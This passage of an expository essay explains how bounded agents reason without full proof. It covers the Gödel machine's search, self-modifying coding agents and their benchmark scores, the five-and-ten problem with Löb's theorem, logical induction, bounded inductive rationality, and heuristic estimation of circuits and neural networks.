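The machine tries proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, instead of trying proofs one at a time in order of length, because a short program can produce a long proof. Each technique w has an initial probability P(w), which is higher for shorter programs. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^−i for up to 2^i × P(w) steps, then erases its temporary results. Each phase allows twice as much time as the one before.

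Suppose a technique has probability 1/8 and would find a useful proof in 10 steps. It gets 8 steps in phase 6, which is too few, and 16 in phase 7, which is enough. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps across all techniques, apart from overhead, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. The machine therefore finds the proof within 2 + 4 + … + 128 = 254 steps, without advance information about which technique would work or how long it would take.

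If a technique needs f steps, the search takes at most about 4f/P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this the optimal order of complexity, because P(w) doesn't depend on the size of the problem. But a technique that takes 100 bits to write may have a probability of 2^−100, and the search could then take about 10^30 times as long as the technique. The machine can try to replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow one to find the proof that justifies the replacement. Schmidhuber also describes an extension that spends half its time on techniques that build on earlier successes.

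Some useful rewrites have no proof. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system with axioms for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore improvements it can't prove. Rice's theorem, a related result, shows that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that this concerns infinite collections of cases, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a fair answer to Rice's theorem, but a proof may still take longer than the machine has. Many useful changes also depend on facts about the environment that the axioms don't include. An engineer may have good evidence that a new search method works better on typical problems without being able to prove it.

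### Measuring instead of proving

Recent programs named after the Gödel machine do not use proofs. They are coding agents, which use a language model to write and test software, and they modify their own code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of agents, has one of them modify its code to create a new agent, and scores the new agent on programming tasks. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), this raised the share of tasks solved from 20 to 50 percent on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. An earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), went from 17 to 53 percent on a different selection of those problems.

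Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's own score is a poor guide to whether it is worth modifying further. Their program instead uses the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent X passes 5 of 10 tests, and its two modified versions pass 2 and 3 of 10. Agent Y passes 4 of 10, and its two versions pass 7 each. X has the better score, but its family has passed 10 of 30 tests and Y's has passed 18 of 30, so the program is more likely to modify Y next. It chooses partly at random, so that families with few tests still get a chance.

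Wang and colleagues compared the three methods from the same starting agent, with up to 800 tests each. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by each method's best agent, and the processor time. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Method | 60 SWE-bench tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
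| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The saving in time is large, but on 60 tasks the difference between 56.7 and 53.3 percent is only two tasks. The optimizer's curse probably inflates these scores too. A more informative run, on 500 tasks, raised the score from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on about 200 tasks from a related set that the search had not used. It solved 40.1 percent of them, compared with 34.8 percent for the starting agent and 39.6 percent for a leading agent designed by people, all using the same language model. The improvement carried over to new tasks, though the lead over the human design was only half a percentage point.

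Wang and colleagues also prove that an agent could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions if it knew exactly how good each agent's best descendant would be. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, that every modification takes one unit of the budget, and that proofs take none. These assumptions remove the problem of deciding when to stop thinking, which the original machine was designed to handle.

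Higher scores have been reported for later systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* gives 78.3 percent on the 60 tasks and 93.3 percent on Polyglot for *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), which used a newer language model. The scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from the method rather than the model.

### Proofs about one's own choice

An agent that reasons by proof faces a further danger if the world it reasons about includes itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the "five and ten" problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. Let A be the amount it takes and U the amount it ends up with. The agent knows its own code and the rules of the game, which are that U equals A.

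The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. If its time runs out first, it takes the ten. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though taking the ten gives more.

The reason is that in classical logic, "if A = 10 then U = 0" counts as true whenever A isn't 10. Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument has four steps:

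1. Suppose there is a proof of P that the agent can find. The agent finds it and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent took 5 and got 5. The second half is also true, because the agent didn't take 10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this conditional statement, since steps 1 and 2 use only the agent's code and the rules of the game.
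4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, any system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P itself. So a proof of P exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

Every step is valid and P is true, but the agent is wrong to treat P as a comparison of its options. The second half of P is true only because the agent didn't take the ten, so it doesn't describe what would have happened if the agent had. More thinking doesn't correct the error, because the proof causes the choice that makes P true.

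Löb's original theorem allows proofs of any length, but another version covers searches with a length limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to show that self-fulfilling proofs can also be helpful. In its example, a program cooperates with another program if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate, and refuses otherwise. When two copies of this program meet and the limit is high enough, each finds the proof, so both cooperate.

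Löb's theorem causes trouble for the Gödel machine as well. Before handing control to a new version that also acts on proofs, the machine might try to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. But if a system could prove this about its own proofs for every statement, Löb's theorem would let it prove every statement, including false ones. The machine that doubled its earnings avoided this difficulty because any later rewrite would happen whether it switched or not, and so cancelled out of the comparison. A machine that replaces its searcher may not avoid it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that don't.

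### Repairs to the five-and-ten agent

One fix is for the agent to search the shortest proofs first and act on the first one that establishes the outcome of both options. This works in the simple game because it is easy to prove that taking 5 gives 5 and taking 10 gives 10. But if the same rules are written in a more complicated way, the proof of these payoffs gets longer, while the misleading proof may not. If the misleading proof is now shorter, the agent finds it first.

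Another idea is that an agent is never completely sure what it will do, since its hardware might fail. An agent that uses ordinary conditional probabilities needs some uncertainty, because the probability of an outcome given an action it certainly won't take is undefined (0/0). But Demski and Garrabrant object that uncertainty doesn't make the comparison between actions sensible. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects the right path to end badly, wherever that path leads, because its circuits are damaged in every case where it goes right.

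An agent can get better evidence by occasionally taking each action at random, without being able to predict when. If it faces many similar choices, it eventually takes the ten and sees that it gets ten dollars. But an action can have different consequences as a rare accident than as a policy. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can tell what kind of person he is. A single random theft might go unpunished, which would make stealing look profitable, but the interviewer wouldn't hire someone who stole as a policy.

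Vladimir Nesov suggested a different repair, called playing chicken with the universe. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* builds it into an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the actions one's earlier self would have wanted to commit to. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether its formal system proves that it won't take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. If the system proves only true statements, it can never prove that the agent won't take the ten, because the agent would then take it. The system therefore can't prove "if A = 10 then U = 0" by first proving "A isn't 10".

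The repair depends on the agent knowing whether a proof exists, and the post gives it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always determine this. A real agent can only search for a limited time. It may also get its proofs from an unreliable source, and *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a malicious proof searcher that gives an agent a valid but misleading proof. Later versions of the agent, written in a special logic of provability, don't need the chicken rule, but that logic can describe few real situations.

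The traveller avoided all this because she treated her choice as something she could set freely, and asked what each option would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant think people do something similar when they take the ten dollars without difficulty, but that nobody yet knows how to describe it formally for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

### Spreading probability evenly

An agent whose search ends without a useful proof still has to choose. Manfred's robot, which had ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime, lists every combination of true and false for a set of statements, ignoring the statements' internal structure. Whenever it proves a theorem, it crosses out the combinations that the theorem excludes. It gives equal probability to the combinations that remain.

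Manfred gives an example with three statements, A, B and C, of which exactly one is true. The robot doesn't know this at first, but proves it in four steps:

| Theorem proved | Combinations left | Those with A true | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 8 | 4 | 4/8 |
| At least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
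| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The last theorem doesn't mention A, but it raises A's probability from 1/4 to 1/3. The robot therefore has to keep track of everything that might be connected to A, even indirectly.

If the robot in this example ran out of time after the third theorem, it would have to bet with a probability of 1/4 for A and 1/2 each for B and C. It would avoid A because it had proved more about A so far, not because it had any real reason to think A less likely than the others. With a different order of proofs, it would have avoided B or C. This is like comparing two sums after subtracting the costs from only one of them. The robot would do better to give A, B and C equal probabilities until it had treated them all in the same way.

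One of Manfred's readers raised a problem about general statements, such as "every number has property Q". The robot starts by giving this a probability of 1/2. It can easily prove that the general statement implies that 1 has the property, that 2 has it, and so on. But each of these theorems excludes combinations in which the general statement is true. After n of them, only one combination with a true general statement remains, against 2^n with a false one, so its probability is

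1/(1 + 2^n).

With three such theorems the probability is 1/9, and with ten it is 1/1,025. If the robot then proves that the individual numbers do have the property, the probability rises, but never above 1/2. Checking a million cases without finding an exception therefore gives the robot no more confidence in the general statement than it had at the start. Since it is usually easier to prove that the general statement implies a case than to prove the case itself, the probability can approach zero although every case is true.

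Manfred agreed with the calculation. He pointed out that there are many more ways for a general statement to be false than true, so the robot is doing what he designed it to do. But the robot can't see what its statements are about, so it can't notice that they follow a pattern.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

Logical induction, proposed by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, can learn from such patterns. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it through an imaginary stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement on day n is the price at which the reasoner will then buy or sell that statement's share.

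The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can exploit its prices. Roughly, this means that no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount of money.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices every statement like "the nth digit of pi is 7" at 50 cents until it has computed the digit. As far as anyone has checked, about one digit in ten is a 7. A trader who sells one share of each statement receives 50 cents per share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents. After 1,000 sales the trader has made about $400, and the profits keep growing. A logical inductor can't allow this, so its prices must approach 10 cents, even for digits it is nowhere near computing.

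Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet this standard. Each day it combines the strategies of a growing list of traders and looks for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. They also showed that, over time, the price of each statement approaches $1 if the statement is provable, $0 if it is disprovable, and a value in between if it is neither. Together, these final prices obey the laws of probability. If a simple program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give new ones a high price soon after they appear on the list, even if their proofs take far longer to find. It can therefore come to trust a pattern before it can prove it, which Manfred's robot cannot do.

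All these results concern what happens eventually. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first billion days, traders could make a great deal of money, but only a finite amount, so the reasoner would still meet the standard. An agent with ten seconds to choose may never get past the nonsense prices. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that the theory doesn't give effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. The algorithm was designed to show that the standard can be met, and it is far too slow to be practical.

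### Following recommendations that pay off

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, but an agent still needs a way to turn those probabilities into a choice. If the agent conditions on its own actions, it can run into the five-and-ten problem again. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for the choices themselves.

Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. They define a hypothesis as a procedure that recommends an option in each decision and predicts its reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate. It must also not keep overestimating the rewards of its own choices.

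An auction can produce this behaviour. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose one hypothesis has 1.9 and always promises 0.9, but the options it chooses bring only 0.2. It loses 0.7 each time it wins, so after two wins it has 0.5 left. A second hypothesis that promises 0.6 and delivers 0.6 can now outbid it, and loses nothing by winning. The first hypothesis occasionally gets a small allowance so that the agent can test it again, but these tests become rarer.

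In a repeated five-and-ten problem, one simple hypothesis recommends taking the ten and promises a reward of ten dollars. The agent has to test this hypothesis by taking the ten, and can't dismiss it with a proof about what would happen if it did. When the agent takes the ten, it gets the promised ten dollars. An agent that kept taking the five would fail the standard.

The agent doesn't need a probability for every outcome or a value for every option. A hypothesis has to put a number only on the option it recommends, and it can choose that option by any method, including direct comparison. But the standard again concerns the long run, so the agent may choose badly any finite number of times while it learns by trial and error. This is reasonable for thousands of small decisions, but not when one wrong choice could be fatal.

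Oesterheld and colleagues also apply the theory to agents that interact. They prove a version of game theory's folk theorem, which describes the strategies that such agents can settle on.

### Assuming independence until an argument says otherwise

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed another way to reason without proof. They observed that mathematicians often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as independent, and revise the estimate when they notice a connection between them. They asked whether a program, called a heuristic estimator, could do this systematically. The program would take a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, and return its best estimate given those arguments.

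The formula used earlier to illustrate counting,

(x or y) and (not x or z),

shows the idea. Each clause is true for 3/4 of all assignments. If the clauses were independent, both would be true for 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of them, or 4.5 out of 8. Now someone points out that the clauses share x. The first can fail only when x is false, and the second only when x is true, so they never fail together. The share of assignments that satisfy both is therefore 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, or 4 out of 8, which is correct.

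This can change a decision. Suppose an agent can choose between a bet that pays 1 if a random assignment satisfies the formula and a lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.55. It should take the bet on the first estimate and the lottery on the second. A heuristic estimate, like Loui's defeasible arguments, holds only until a better argument is found. The first estimate is open to the commenter's objection that pieces of information are rarely independent, but the method provides a way to correct the estimate. Christiano and colleagues had partial methods for particular kinds of expression, but no general estimator with all the properties they wanted.

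In February 2025 Neyman, who works at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Christiano founded, published a conjecture about whether enough good arguments exist. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and in a random circuit about one in 2^n of these, or about 2^n inputs, should give an output that also ends in n zeros. A circuit with no such inputs would be an enormous coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with none has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that hardly any random circuits have an explanation that passes the check. The explanation doesn't have to be a proof, since the program may occasionally accept one for a circuit that does have such inputs. If the conjecture is true, very surprising facts of this kind have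 a reason that an agent could in principle use, though finding it might still take too long.

During 2025 the centre worked mainly on a more practical test, which is to estimate the average output of a neural network from its internal structure at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. This is easy for a single unit that outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ. A program can compute this in one step, while an estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006σ. With many layers, the inputs to later units are no longer exactly normal or independent, so the program has to track the most important connections between them. Trained networks are harder than random ones, because training creates many connections that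 an assumption of independence would miss.
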